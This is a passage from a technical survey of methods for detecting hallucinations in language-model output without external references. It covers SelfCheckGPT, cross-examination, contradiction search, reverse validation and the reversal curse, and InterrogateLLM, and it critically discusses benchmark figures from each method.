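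Manakul and colleagues tested how useful the samples were by replacing them with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The method is then no longer zero-resource, but the comparison gives a sense of how well a model's own repetitions can replace a reference. With the prompt variant, scores for finding non-factual sentences barely differed (93.6 with Wikipedia, 93.4 with samples). On the harder test in the middle column, Wikipedia raised the score from 53.2 to 65.3, and it raised the passage correlation from 78.3 to 85.9. Samples can apparently show that a model has no information about a person, but they are less good at identifying its errors when it has some. The comparison somewhat favors Wikipedia because, as Yang and colleagues note, the human annotators also used WikiBio as their reference.

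The word-counting variant's passage correlation fell from 64.7 to 28.7 with Wikipedia, because a single paragraph has too little text for useful word counts.

If a model doesn't reveal its token probabilities, a checker can also run the finished text through an open model and use that model's probabilities instead, but this worked badly. With LLaMA-30B as the substitute, average token probability had a passage correlation of 21.7, compared with 57.0 for GPT-3's own probabilities. With OPT-30B, an older open model, the correlation was −32.1, so passages with more errors tended to get higher probabilities. Manakul and colleagues suggest that each model has its own way of writing, so a substitute assigns some ordinary words a low probability just because it would have phrased the sentence differently. LLaMA-30B did better when they measured how spread out its predictions were instead of how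 probable the actual words were, but the correlation still didn't get above 36.

### Asking the model outright

Asking a model whether its answer is true would take far less computation. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) tried this with ChatGPT on four sets of 1,000 short factual questions. After each answer, they asked the model whether it was sure and counted "no" as a flag. This caught only 18% to 36% of the false answers, but 78% to 85% of the flagged answers were false. Telling the model beforehand to reply "I don't know" when unsure caught 52% to 67%, but on two of the four question sets about half of those flags were wrong.

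Whole passages are harder to check. When Yang and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the PHD passages, it flagged none of them. ChatGPT had written the passages itself, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Llama-2 7B, which hadn't written them, flagged only one.

Newer models can do this to some extent, depending on what they are judging. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) asked three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters whether a text was accurate:

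| AUROC of direct judging | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate true-or-false statements | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Sentences from the WikiBio passages | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Whole WikiBio passages | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

On whole passages, two of the three models were barely better than chance. The rows differ in more than length. The separate statements are about things like cities, animals and chemical elements, and researchers made most of the false ones by swapping in a detail from another entry. A model is more likely to detect a wrong capital city than a false claim about where a minor politician studied.

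### Cross-examination

Cohen and colleagues' own method is modeled on cross-examination in court, where a lawyer who can't prove that a witness is lying can ask about surrounding details until two answers conflict. One language model, the examiner, generates questions about a claim from another, the examinee, which then generates answers. The same model can fill both roles with different prompts.

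The examination has three stages. The examiner receives the claim and writes some questions, which the examinee answers one at a time. The examiner then reads the answers and decides whether to ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds. Finally, it must declare the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the examiner rejects the claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera, after the examinee names Hymenaeus when asked who the god of marriage is and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus when asked about her.

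ChatGPT asked about seven questions per claim. Many reworded the original question, while others checked something that would have to be true if the claim were true. For example, to check that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, the examiner asked whether he was known for directing any films.

When ChatGPT examined its own answers three times and the majority verdict was used, it caught 76% to 84% of the false answers, and 82% to 87% of the answers it flagged were false. This worked much better than asking "are you sure?". The precision is also impressive because only 19% of the answers in one of the question sets were false.

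Some details of the experiment make the method look slightly better than it is. In about 15% of ChatGPT's examinations, the examiner never reached a clear verdict, and Cohen and colleagues counted these as rejections. That is a sensible default, but it raises recall even though the examiner found no contradiction. They also credit the follow-up questions with a large gain, because GPT-3's F1 on one question set fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. But the 78.0 came from a vote over three examinations. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so most of the gain may have come from the vote.

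Cross-examination fails when the examinee's errors agree with each other. In one case, the examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). When the examiner asked how many vertices an octahedron has, the examinee again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. These answers are consistent with each other because they describe a cube. Among the examinations that Cohen and colleagues read, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim.

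### Why the examinee repeated the passage

Those experiments tested only single statements. When Yang and colleagues applied the method to whole passages, the examiner labeled every passage correct. They read the dialogues and found that the examinee was taking its answers from the passage instead of from what it had learned in training.

This is because a language model chooses each token based on all the text before it, which here includes the passage. If the passage gives 1931 as Mary Holt's year of birth and the examiner asks when she was born, 1931 is by far the most probable reply, even if the model would have given a different year without the passage. An eight-sentence passage contains the answer to nearly any question an examiner would think to ask about it. A single claim contains only one fact, so the model still has to draw on its training to answer most questions about that claim.

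Yang and colleagues shortened the original prompt from "Please answer the following questions regarding your claim" to "Please answer the following questions". They also removed the earlier dialogue from the examinee's input, so it received the questions without the passage. The examiner could then find conflicts, but the revised method still missed most of the hallucinated passages.

The change makes cross-examination more like SelfCheckGPT. The examinee is no longer given a statement to defend, and the examiner compares the passage with fresh answers. SelfCheckGPT avoids the copying problem because the model writes its samples from the original prompt, without seeing its main answer. Any method that questions a model about its own text needs to keep the detail being tested out of the prompt.

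### Looking for contradictions

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, check a model's text one detail at a time. If a model writes two sentences that contradict each other, at least one must be false, so their method can detect an error without looking anything up.

The main task is to get the model to write a second sentence that could contradict the first. In one example, ChatGPT had written that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. A small extraction program reduced the sentence to subject, relation and object, and the method deleted the object, leaving "He; was born; _". ChatGPT was then given the text that came before the sentence, along with this gap, and had to write a sentence that filled it. It wrote that he was born in 1960.

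A model then reads both sentences, explains whether they conflict, and answers yes or no. If the sentences conflict, it rewrites the original sentence without the disputed part, which leaves "William T. Freeman was born in the United States". The method goes through the whole text three times and deletes any sentence that still has a conflict.

The gap has to give the model the right amount of freedom. Mündler and colleagues also tried two other prompts, which worked much less well. Asking the model to rephrase a sentence left it too little room to contradict itself, and asking it to continue the text let it write about something else.

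With this method, 17.7% of the sentences in ChatGPT's encyclopedia-style texts contradicted a second version. ChatGPT recognised such contradictions with an F1 of about 80%, and the rewriting removed up to 89.5% of them. About 35% of ChatGPT's contradictions concerned things the researchers could neither confirm nor refute on Wikipedia or the web, so a system that relies on search would have had no evidence to check them against.

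That F1 score is for recognising contradictions between two given sentences, a narrower task than finding hallucinations. A false sentence that the model writes the same way twice doesn't count as an error in this test. A contradiction also doesn't show which sentence is wrong. Both were false in 63% of ChatGPT's contradictions, but in the other 37% one was true, and when that was the original, the method removed a correct detail. Showing the model the preceding text adds another risk, because if that text contains a mistake, both versions of the next sentence may well agree with it.

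### Checking facts instead of sentences

Work from 2025 mostly refines these ideas. FactSelfCheck, by Sawczyn and colleagues, works much like SelfCheckGPT but checks individual facts instead of sentences. A model first lists the people, places and things in the passage, then the relations between them, and uses both lists to write out the facts in each sentence. One version then checks whether the text of each sample supports each fact.

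Another version extracts facts from the samples too and counts how often each one comes up:

*H*(*f*) = 1 − (number of samples that contain fact *f*) / (number of samples)

A fact that appears in 13 of 20 samples scores 0.35. Counting works only if the same fact is worded the same way each time, so the method makes the model reuse the passage's lists when it reads the samples. Otherwise "member of" in one text and "belonged to" in another would count as different facts.

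On the WikiBio passages, asking questions about the text detected false facts better than counting did, with an AUC-PR of 93.4 against 88.0 (random guessing scores 65.8). GPT-4o labeled the 5,488 facts in this test by comparing them with Wikipedia, so the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

FactSelfCheck was slightly worse than SelfCheckGPT at finding false sentences in these biographies, but did better on Sawczyn and colleagues' second dataset, which covers many other subjects. There, FactSelfCheck scored 48.5 by counting facts, and SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant scored 46.9. SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant scored only 32.6, although it had been within about a point of the prompt variant on biographies. Random guessing would score 21.7. These differences are a good reason not to choose a detector on its WikiBio results alone.

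Checking individual facts instead of sentences takes more computation, as checking any smaller unit does. With 20 samples, the WikiBio passages need about 110,000 model calls instead of 38,000, not counting the calls that extract the facts.

### Looking at what would come next

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context*, a model reads the text up to and including the sentence being tested and writes several possible next sentences. The method then adds these to an existing detector's prompt. A false sentence makes later false sentences more likely, so errors in the continuations are evidence that the tested sentence is false too.

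Adding four continuations helped in most combinations, but usually only slightly. Averaged over six datasets, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.748 with Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.694 to 0.724 with Gemma 3 12B, and from 0.667 to 0.673 with Qwen 2.5 7B. A version of Mündler and colleagues' contradiction search improved more, by 0.02 to 0.06. Direct judging of whole WikiBio passages also improved, but the best result was only 0.595.

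Four of the six datasets come from the contradiction study, and their labels are unreliable. The researchers counted the original sentence as hallucinated whenever it contradicted a second version, but they acknowledge that the original may have been the true one.

Continuations take far fewer tokens than whole new answers. On ChatGPT's texts, Llama 3.1 used about 43 tokens for a continuation and 318 for an alternative answer, so seven continuations used about as many tokens as one more answer. Using those tokens for continuations sometimes worked better than using them for another answer.

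The same experiments tested SelfCheckGPT with detector models that hadn't written the text. With four samples from the detector, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on GPT-3's WikiBio sentences was 0.67 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen. The samples reflect the information the detector has, so if Gemma has less information about a person than GPT-3 did, its samples will disagree with GPT-3's true sentences as well as its false ones.

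### Making repetition cheaper

Generating many samples is the most computationally demanding part of a consistency check, and much of the work is redundant. For example, a model asked repeatedly for the capital of Brazil will often start its answer with "The capital of Brazil is". *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that with Llama-2 7B, more than 70% of pairs of answers to the same question began with the same words. The paper's system stores the model's calculations for each answer and reuses them as long as a new answer matches a stored one, without changing the model's probabilities.

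Two further tricks change the sampled answers. The system takes a token without sampling when the model is more than 80% sure of it, and it makes words that seem unimportant to the answer more predictable, so that more answers share a beginning. All the tricks together made sampling 1.9 to 2.8 times as fast on four sets of short questions. In most cases, the average AUROC over seven detectors changed by at most half a point out of 100. Individual results changed more. For example, SelfCheckGPT with Mistral 7B fell from 65.1 to 60.1 on one question set.

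In a test with Llama-2 on trivia questions, the harmless step of exact reuse skipped 57% of the token calculations, and adding the two tricks raised this to 67%. The system needs a model running on the user's own machines, because commercial interfaces don't let users reuse calculations across answers. It will probably save less on long passages, because reuse stops at the first word that differs, and two biographies of the same person can differ in the opening sentence.

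In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) cut the number of samples to one. They ask the question again, but start the reply with the words "I am not sure but it could be" and let the model finish it. An NLI model then compares the two answers, and the hallucination score is its raw score for contradiction minus its raw score for agreement.

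They tested this on GPT-3's short answers to factual questions, using the same version that wrote the WikiBio passages. On NQ-open, a set of real search queries, 90% of the correct answers stayed the same after the change of wording, compared with 43% of the wrong ones. Checking against a single extra answer gave an AUROC of 0.741, while SelfCheckGPT with eight samples scored 0.681. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.727 and 0.730.

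Starting the reply with "It must be" worked nearly as well as an expression of doubt on NQ-open (0.723) and better on HotpotQA (0.746), so the doubt itself may not be what matters. Any change from the usual wording may be enough to alter an answer that the model gives with low confidence.

The other 43% of wrong answers on NQ-open didn't change. Joo and colleagues checked whether the model's confidence dropped more on these than on correct answers. It mostly didn't, and in most of the tests the drop in confidence separated wrong answers from correct ones no better than chance.

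## How does reverse validation work, and when is its reasoning sound?

Reverse validation gives the model all the details in a passage but hides the name of the subject, then asks who or what they describe. A consistency check instead keeps the detail under test out of the prompt and looks at whether the model produces it again. Yang and colleagues designed reverse validation in 2023 for passages about one subject, such as a person, a band or a sports league.

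### The three stages

1. The model turns the passage into a query that contains its details but not the subject's name.
2. The model answers the query with a name. This prompt contains only the query, so the model can't copy the name from the passage.
3. A program compares the two names. If they match, the passage passes, and otherwise the program flags it.

Yang and colleagues write the original task as P(*R* | *Q*), the probability of a response *R* given a user's question *Q*. When the question is about one entity, this becomes P(*I* | *E*), the probability of the information *I* given the entity *E*. The second stage reverses this to P(*E* | *I*), the probability of the entity given the information.

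The two probabilities are related by Bayes' rule:

P(*E* | *I*) = P(*I* | *E*) × P(*E*) / P(*I*)

If a model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule, a model that could describe a chemist's career given her name could also name her given a description of her career, as long as the career was distinctive enough. But a language model doesn't apply Bayes' rule when it answers, and the way it predicts tokens doesn't guarantee that the two directions agree.

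The method treats the model as a database of entities and facts about them. A hallucinated detail is then a false search condition, which should lead to the wrong entity or to none. If the search returns the right entity, Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has stored the information and didn't make it up.

### Two ways to write the query

In the first variant, which Yang and colleagues call question generation, the model is told to write one question that uses all the information in the passage and has the subject as its answer. The question must not include the subject's name, since that would give away the answer. The model is then given a second prompt to answer the question as briefly as possible, which makes the name easier to compare.

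In the second variant, entity matching, the model writes a numbered list of the subject's features, again without the name. It is then given the list as requirements and prompted to name an entity that meets them, or the closest match it can find if none meets them all. It must also state what percentage of the requirements the entity meets. The passage passes only if the name matches the subject's and the percentage is above 90.

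The percentage is included because a model that can't find a perfect match may still return a partial one. Yang and colleagues also noticed that the model would list the requirements the entity didn't meet, which gives a user some idea of where the error might be, while the question variant doesn't.

Here is a constructed illustration, in which the chemist, the passage and the model's answers are all invented:

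> Mary Holt was a British chemist. She was born in Leeds in 1931 and studied at Durham. From 1962 she taught at Bristol, where she developed a dye for staining nerve cells. She wrote the textbook *Colour and Carbon* and won a national chemistry prize in 1978.

| | Question variant | List variant |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Which British chemist, born in Leeds in 1931, studied at Durham, taught at Bristol from 1962, developed a dye for staining nerve cells, wrote *Colour and Carbon* and won a national chemistry prize in 1978? | 1. British chemist; 2. born in Leeds; 3. born in 1931; 4. studied at Durham; 5. taught at Bristol from 1962; 6. developed a dye for staining nerve cells; 7. wrote *Colour and Carbon*; 8. won a national chemistry prize in 1978 |
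| Answer if every detail is true | Mary Holt (passes) | Mary Holt, 100% (passes) |
| Answer if only the birth year is wrong | Mary Holt (passes, a miss) | Mary Holt, 87.5% (flagged) |
| Answer if most details are invented | Another chemist (flagged) | Another chemist, 37.5% (flagged) |

Both variants work as intended on the mostly invented passage, because little in it could identify Holt. They differ when only one detail is wrong.

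### A wrong detail need not mislead the search

A strict database search for a chemist born in Leeds in 1931 returns nothing if Holt was born in 1928. A language model instead produces a probable name given the whole query, so seven correct details can easily outweigh the wrong birth year.

A rough calculation suggests that the search would often find Holt even if a quarter of the details were false. Suppose a model has learned about a million people, and each of the eight details in the query fits one in 20 of them, independently of the others. If one detail is wrong for Holt, the expected number of other people who fit at least seven is about 0.006, so she is almost certainly still the best match. The expected number who fit at least as well as she does rises to about 0.4 with two wrong details and about 15 with three. Real details aren't independent, and some identify a person by themselves.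 The title of the textbook might be enough, even if everything else were wrong.

*IRC-Bench* (Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin, 2026) studies a similar task, though not for detecting hallucinations. Models read short first-person memories from which the name of a person, place or event has been removed, and try to supply it. In a test on 200 passages, GPT-4o's accuracy was 33.5% with the full text and 12.9% with a single sentence. So the model usually needed clues from several sentences, but sometimes one was enough. The other sentences could then be full of errors without changing the answer.

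The problem should be worst for famous subjects, since a model needs few clues to name them. Yang and colleagues' method missed a passage that gave an outdated number of teams for the National Hockey League. They attribute the miss to outdated training data, but a model asked to name "a professional ice hockey league in North America" would probably give the same answer whatever number of teams the question included. Errors in the relation between two facts are also easy to miss. For example, Einstein is the obvious answer to "Which physicist won the Nobel Prize for the theory of relativity?", even though his prize was not for relativity.

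So a recovered name is good evidence that the model associates at least some of the details with the subject. A strict passage-level verdict requires good evidence for each detail, which a recovered name doesn't provide.

### What the 90% rule can and can't catch

The list variant deals with this by counting. If the model counts correctly, one wrong feature in eight leaves 87.5% correct, and the program flags the passage even though the name is right. But one wrong feature in twelve leaves 91.7% correct, and the program doesn't flag the passage.

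| Features in the list | One wrong | Two wrong | Three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87.5%, flagged | 75.0%, flagged | 62.5%, flagged |
| 10 | 90.0%, flagged | 80.0%, flagged | 70.0%, flagged |
| 12 | 91.7%, passes | 83.3%, flagged | 75.0%, flagged |
| 21 | 95.2%, passes | 90.5%, passes | 85.7%, flagged |
| 35 | 97.1%, passes | 94.3%, passes | 91.4%, passes |

A passage with *w* wrong features passes if the list has more than 10*w* features. PHD's labels allow no errors, so the rule is too lenient for any list of more than ten features. With 35 features, about one for each claim in an average ChatGPT biography, a passage with up to three errors still passes.

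Like any score based on claims, the percentage also depends on how the model splits the passage. "Born in Leeds in 1931", for example, can count as one feature or two.

It's also doubtful that the model counts correctly. It generates the percentage as text, and may do so without checking the features one by one. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the passage was about the history of Jordan, and ChatGPT answered that the country of Jordan met 100% of the requirements.

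To count carefully and give Holt 87.5%, the model has to reject "born in 1931" while that date is in its prompt. This is close to asking it directly whether the passage is true, a task ChatGPT did very badly at on PHD. A list of separate features may be easier to judge than running text, and the model has at least had to find the name by itself, but the variant's advantage over a single question still comes from a step that resembles direct judging.

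### When the details fit more than one subject

Inferring a hallucination from a failed search also has problems. The simplest is that a true description may fit more than one person. If the passage about Holt said only that she was a British chemist who studied at Durham and taught at Bristol, many people would fit, and the model could correctly name someone else.

Fang and colleagues raise this objection to methods that turn a single fact into a question, and they add more facts to the question to narrow down the answers. A query built from a whole passage already has this advantage, but it helps less when the passage is vague and gives the model few specific details.

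Bayes' rule suggests that true passages about obscure people are more likely to fail reverse validation. The term P(*E*) is larger for subjects that the model has seen often, so if a description fits both an obscure chemist and a famous one, the model will tend to name the famous one.

Some of Aperstein and colleagues' passages contain too few clues to identify the answer. In one, the speaker remembers working in the warehouse of a national department store in Redwood City after leaving the Navy in 1966. The answer is Montgomery Ward, but nothing in the text rules out its competitors. GPT-4o judged the answer recoverable or probably recoverable in only 42% of 500 sampled passages. The answer should be easier to recover from encyclopedia articles, because they are about the subject and don't just mention it in passing.

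### The reversal curse

A true and distinctive passage can still fail reverse validation if the model has learned the facts in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this problem in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with invented people, so that the models couldn't have seen the facts before.

Some of the facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each group had 30 facts, and each fact came in 30 wordings that kept the same order. A third group gave facts about other people in both orders, in case this helped the model learn that such statements can be reversed. After training GPT-3 further on all of this, the researchers asked about the first two groups in both directions:

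| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

The first row is closer to reverse validation because encyclopedia articles usually start with the name, though the second row's numbers are better known. For the facts in the first row, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Larger models and models trained on more data did no better.

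Berglund and colleagues then tested GPT-4 on real facts. It could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the celebrity in only 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but given her name, it couldn't name her son. This result is less certain than the first, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and its training may have made it less likely to answer questions about private people.

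The reversal curse affects only what a model has to recall from training. If "A is B" is in the prompt, GPT-4 reliably infers that B is A.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) reports probably the closest controlled test of reverse validation's second stage. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave six details, including the birth date, university and employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

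When the training biographies varied enough in wording and sentence order, the models could answer questions such as "Which city was this person born in?" with over 96% accuracy. But when the researchers gave all six details and asked for just the first name, accuracy was close to zero. It improved only if the training biographies put some of the details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models "cannot be used as databases", but Yang and colleagues propose to use them that way.

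The reversal curse applies only when the original subject is the answer to the reversed question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". For example, "Holt is a British chemist" doesn't imply that a British chemist is Holt, so a model that names a different British chemist hasn't failed to reverse the statement.

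### What causes the curse

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training changes a model. Training on "A is B" adjusts the model's weights to make B more likely after A. The update may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but it need not add information about A to the representation of B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the problem partly to the training objective.

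Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, found that models retain some of the information they fail to recall in reverse. They trained Llama 3 8B on the name-first facts, then gave it the descriptions. It scored 2.7 out of 100 when it had to produce the name, but chose the right name from four options 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They conclude that the main problem is recalling a fact backwards rather than linking the name to the description. They also found that models tend to start their recall from a name in the question, but a reverse query leaves out the subject's name.

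Several groups have reduced the reversal curse by changing how models are trained. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping the words of each name in their normal order. On the same kind of invented biographies, recovery of the full name from all six details rose from 0% to 99%, but recovery from the birth date alone stayed at 0%. The gain on real facts was much smaller. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and ten attempts, a model with 1.4 billion parameters named the celebrity 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained normally with the same amount of computation.

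Another approach hides parts of a sentence during training and has the model fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, show that this works only if the training sometimes hides the entity that the reversed question will ask for. When the training never hid that entity, accuracy on reversed questions fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could test this. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse looked like separate entries, so the training seems to add a second fact instead of making the first one reversible.

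Diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right, should in theory be less prone to reversal failures, but *DiffER* (2026) still finds such failures in them. Some occur because the model treats a name such as "Harry Potter" as two separate pieces.

Two other papers report more complete solutions. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, use a different model design, and *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) adds data to the training. But all of these remedies require training a model, so someone who wants to check a passage with an existing model can't use them.

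### How much of it remains in newer models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured the reversal curse in 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question asked for the part of the fact that came later in the article, and a reverse question asked for the part that came first. The researchers counted only facts that a model could reproduce when given the original text leading up to them, so a wrong answer suggested that the model had failed to recall the fact, not that it had never learned it.

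Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reverse ones. Reasoning added about 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. As in Lin and colleagues' experiment, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list.

This gap is far smaller than the one Berglund and colleagues found. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the facts in Wikipedia often appear elsewhere in a different order, while the invented facts appeared in only one order. But the newer test is more realistic for a checker. It also suggests that letting the model reason before it names the subject is an easy improvement, though this may not help every model. In Aperstein and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o did about the same whether or not it wrote out its reasoning first (33.5%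 correct with reasoning and 33.3% without, both at temperature 0).

Multiple choice would make wrong details even less likely to lead the model to a different name, though it may be another way around the reversal curse. A model that only has to pick Mary Holt from four names can do so from one or two true details, even if the rest are false.

### Does the curse cause false alarms in reverse validation?

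Nobody seems to have tested this. It clearly doesn't ruin the method, since Yang and colleagues' results imply that the list variant passed 175 of the 300 PHD passages. For each pass, ChatGPT had to recover the exact name. Real training data is large and varied, so ChatGPT had probably seen many of these facts in both orders.

Obscure subjects should be the exception, because a fact that appears only once in the training data appears in only one order. The false alarms partly fit this. The list variant flagged about 33 of the 60 factual passages on the most obscure subjects (55%), 12 of 76 in the middle group (16%) and 20 of 86 on the most popular subjects (23%), as calculated from the published precision and recall. ChatGPT had written all of these passages correctly when given the name, so many of the failures occurred only in the reverse direction.

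Ambiguous details and variations in names could produce a similar pattern, and the curse doesn't explain why the most popular subjects did worse than the middle group. To separate the causes, one could take the true passages that were flagged and ask the model to pick the correct name from a list. If it picked correctly, and a person confirmed that the description fitted nobody else, the problem would probably be recall.

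### When the right name fails to match

Some false alarms come from the third stage, where the model finds the right subject but the name it gives doesn't match the one the program checks for. For a passage about Maximilian II Emanuel, ChatGPT answered "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", who is the same man. For the passage about the history of Jordan, it answered "Jordan". Yang and colleagues used exact string matching, so both passages failed. They say such cases are very common and the main source of this type of error.

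The paper calls these cases "false negatives", but its own definition of precision treats non-factual passages as the positive class. A factual passage that the method rejects is therefore a false positive, or false alarm. The passages the paper labels "false positives" are non-factual ones that the method misses.

Aperstein and colleagues' results give an idea of the size of the problem. GPT-4o's accuracy was 27.0% when answers had to match exactly and 33.3% when known alternative names also counted, so exact matching rejected about a fifth of the answers that the looser rule accepted. The alternative names came from Wikidata, an online database, so a checker that used them would no longer be zero-resource.

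A simpler rule would accept an answer if one name contains the other. This would accept "Jordan" for "History of Jordan", but it would also accept "Pearl Harbor" for "Attack on Pearl Harbor", although one is a place and the other an event. It would still reject "Max Emanuel" for "Maximilian II Emanuel", because neither name contains the other.

Yang and colleagues tried asking a language model whether the answer referred to the original subject. Precision rose, as they had hoped, but recall fell considerably. They don't explain the fall, but the redundancy of the details is a likely reason. Suppose the passage on Maximilian II Emanuel had contained a wrong date. ChatGPT might still have answered "Max Emanuel" from the other details, and exact matching would have flagged the passage for the spelling of the name. That would count as a correct detection even though the wrong date didn't cause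 it. Looser matching removes these accidental detections along with the false alarms. The model that compares the names may also accept a related but different subject, which would let more hallucinated passages through.

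## What other forms does reverse checking take?

Reverse validation asks the model only to name a passage's subject, and a few true details can be enough to identify it even when others are false. Other methods ask the model to recover the original question, one part of a single fact, or the answer to a question about one claim. Checking less text at a time leaves fewer true details that could mask a false one, but it takes more model calls.

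### Recovering the question

Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024), in *InterrogateLLM*, have a model reconstruct a question from its answer. Their method assumes a few-shot prompt, which is a prompt that starts with some worked examples. It has five steps:

1. The model receives several pairs of questions and answers, followed by the new question, and writes an answer.
2. A program reverses each pair, so that every answer comes before its question, and adds the new answer at the end. The natural way to continue this text is with a question.
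3. A model continues the reversed prompt *K* times, which gives *K* reconstructed questions. The experiments used *K* = 5.
4. An embedding model turns the original question and each reconstruction into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar meanings. The score is the average cosine similarity between them.
5. If the score is below a threshold τ, set at 0.91, the program flags the answer.

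If *q* is the vector of the original question and *q*ₖ the vector of reconstruction *k*, the score is

sim = (1/*K*) Σₖ (*q* · *q*ₖ) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*q*ₖ‖)

Low similarity therefore indicates a hallucination. The paper's algorithm follows this rule, but one sentence in the text mistakenly describes flagging answers whose similarity is above the threshold.

The reversed examples show the model what kind of question to write. After a few cast lists, each followed by a question like "What actors played in the 1995 movie *Jumanji*?", the model only has to work out the title and year for the last list. The five reconstructions use rising temperatures, from 0.6 to 0.92, in case the model would otherwise write the same question every time. On questions about films, this raised the average AUROC from 0.803 to 0.813.

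The tests covered the casts of 3,000 films, 3,000 books' authors and publication years, and the capitals of 181 countries. Simple programs labelled the answers by comparing them with the datasets' records. For a film, the program divided the number of names in both the answer and the record by the number in either, and counted a result below 80% as a hallucination.

That rule is rough because it penalizes missing names as well as false ones. The paper's example cast for *Jumanji* has 26 names. An answer with ten of them and no false ones would overlap by only 38% and count as hallucinated. An answer with all 26 and one invented actor would overlap by 96% and count as true. Llama-2 7B's 87% hallucination rate on films may therefore include many answers that were only incomplete.

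The AUROC results for films and books were:

| Answers being checked | InterrogateLLM, same model reconstructs | InterrogateLLM, three models reconstruct | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| GPT-3, books | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama-2 7B, films | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2 7B, books | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama-2 13B, films | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
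| Llama-2 13B, books | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

When three models reconstructed the questions, InterrogateLLM always did better than SelfCheckGPT. Its lead was smaller when only the model that wrote the answers reconstructed the questions, and SelfCheckGPT did better on Llama-2 7B's answers about books. SelfCheckGPT had some advantage in the Llama comparisons, though, because GPT-3 did its judging throughout. Yehuda and colleagues noticed that SelfCheckGPT's samples often repeated the mistake in the original answer. Reconstructing the question uses a different prompt, which may not trigger the same mistake.

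The results on capitals look much better but are probably weaker evidence for the method. GPT-3 got every capital right, while Llama-2 7B got 25% wrong and the larger Llama-2 13B got 60% wrong. InterrogateLLM detected these errors with an AUROC of at least 0.95. But a baseline that only measured how similar the question was to the answer, without reconstructing the question, also reached about 0.96, so the wrong answers were probably off-topic or badly formed rather than plausible wrong cities.

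In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran InterrogateLLM on somewhat newer models as a baseline for a white-box detector. InterrogateLLM's average AUROC over seven datasets, including mathematics and programming, was 0.707 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.715 for Llama 3.1 8B. Semantic entropy, a consistency check described below, scored about 0.01 lower on both models.

### When a wrong answer leads back to the right question

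Suppose a model wrongly answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Sydney is so closely associated with Australia that the reversed prompt will very likely produce "What is the capital of Australia?", which would let the wrong answer pass the check.

Yehuda and colleagues saw this happen in two ways. Sometimes a model hallucinated an answer and then reconstructed the original question from it, as if it had learned the false association in both directions. Using several models reduced the problem, presumably because another model is less likely to have learned the same association. In other cases the answer was mostly true, such as a full cast with one extra actor, and the true names were enough to identify the film. Many such answers count as true under the 80% rule, so missing them hardly lowers the method's scores above.

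False alarms occur when several questions share an answer. If an author published two books in 2002, the author's name and the year fit both titles, and the model may reconstruct the question about the other book.

With a question such as "Who is Mary Holt?", the model only has to recover the name, so InterrogateLLM becomes reverse validation with five attempts and a softer comparison, which might accept "Max Emanuel" for "Maximilian II Emanuel" where exact matching rejected it. But an embedding model also gives similar embeddings to "Who is Mary Holt?" and "Who is Mary Hall?". The threshold of 0.91 came from pairs of Quora questions, so the method probably needs a new one for biographies.

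### Recovering the parts of a fact

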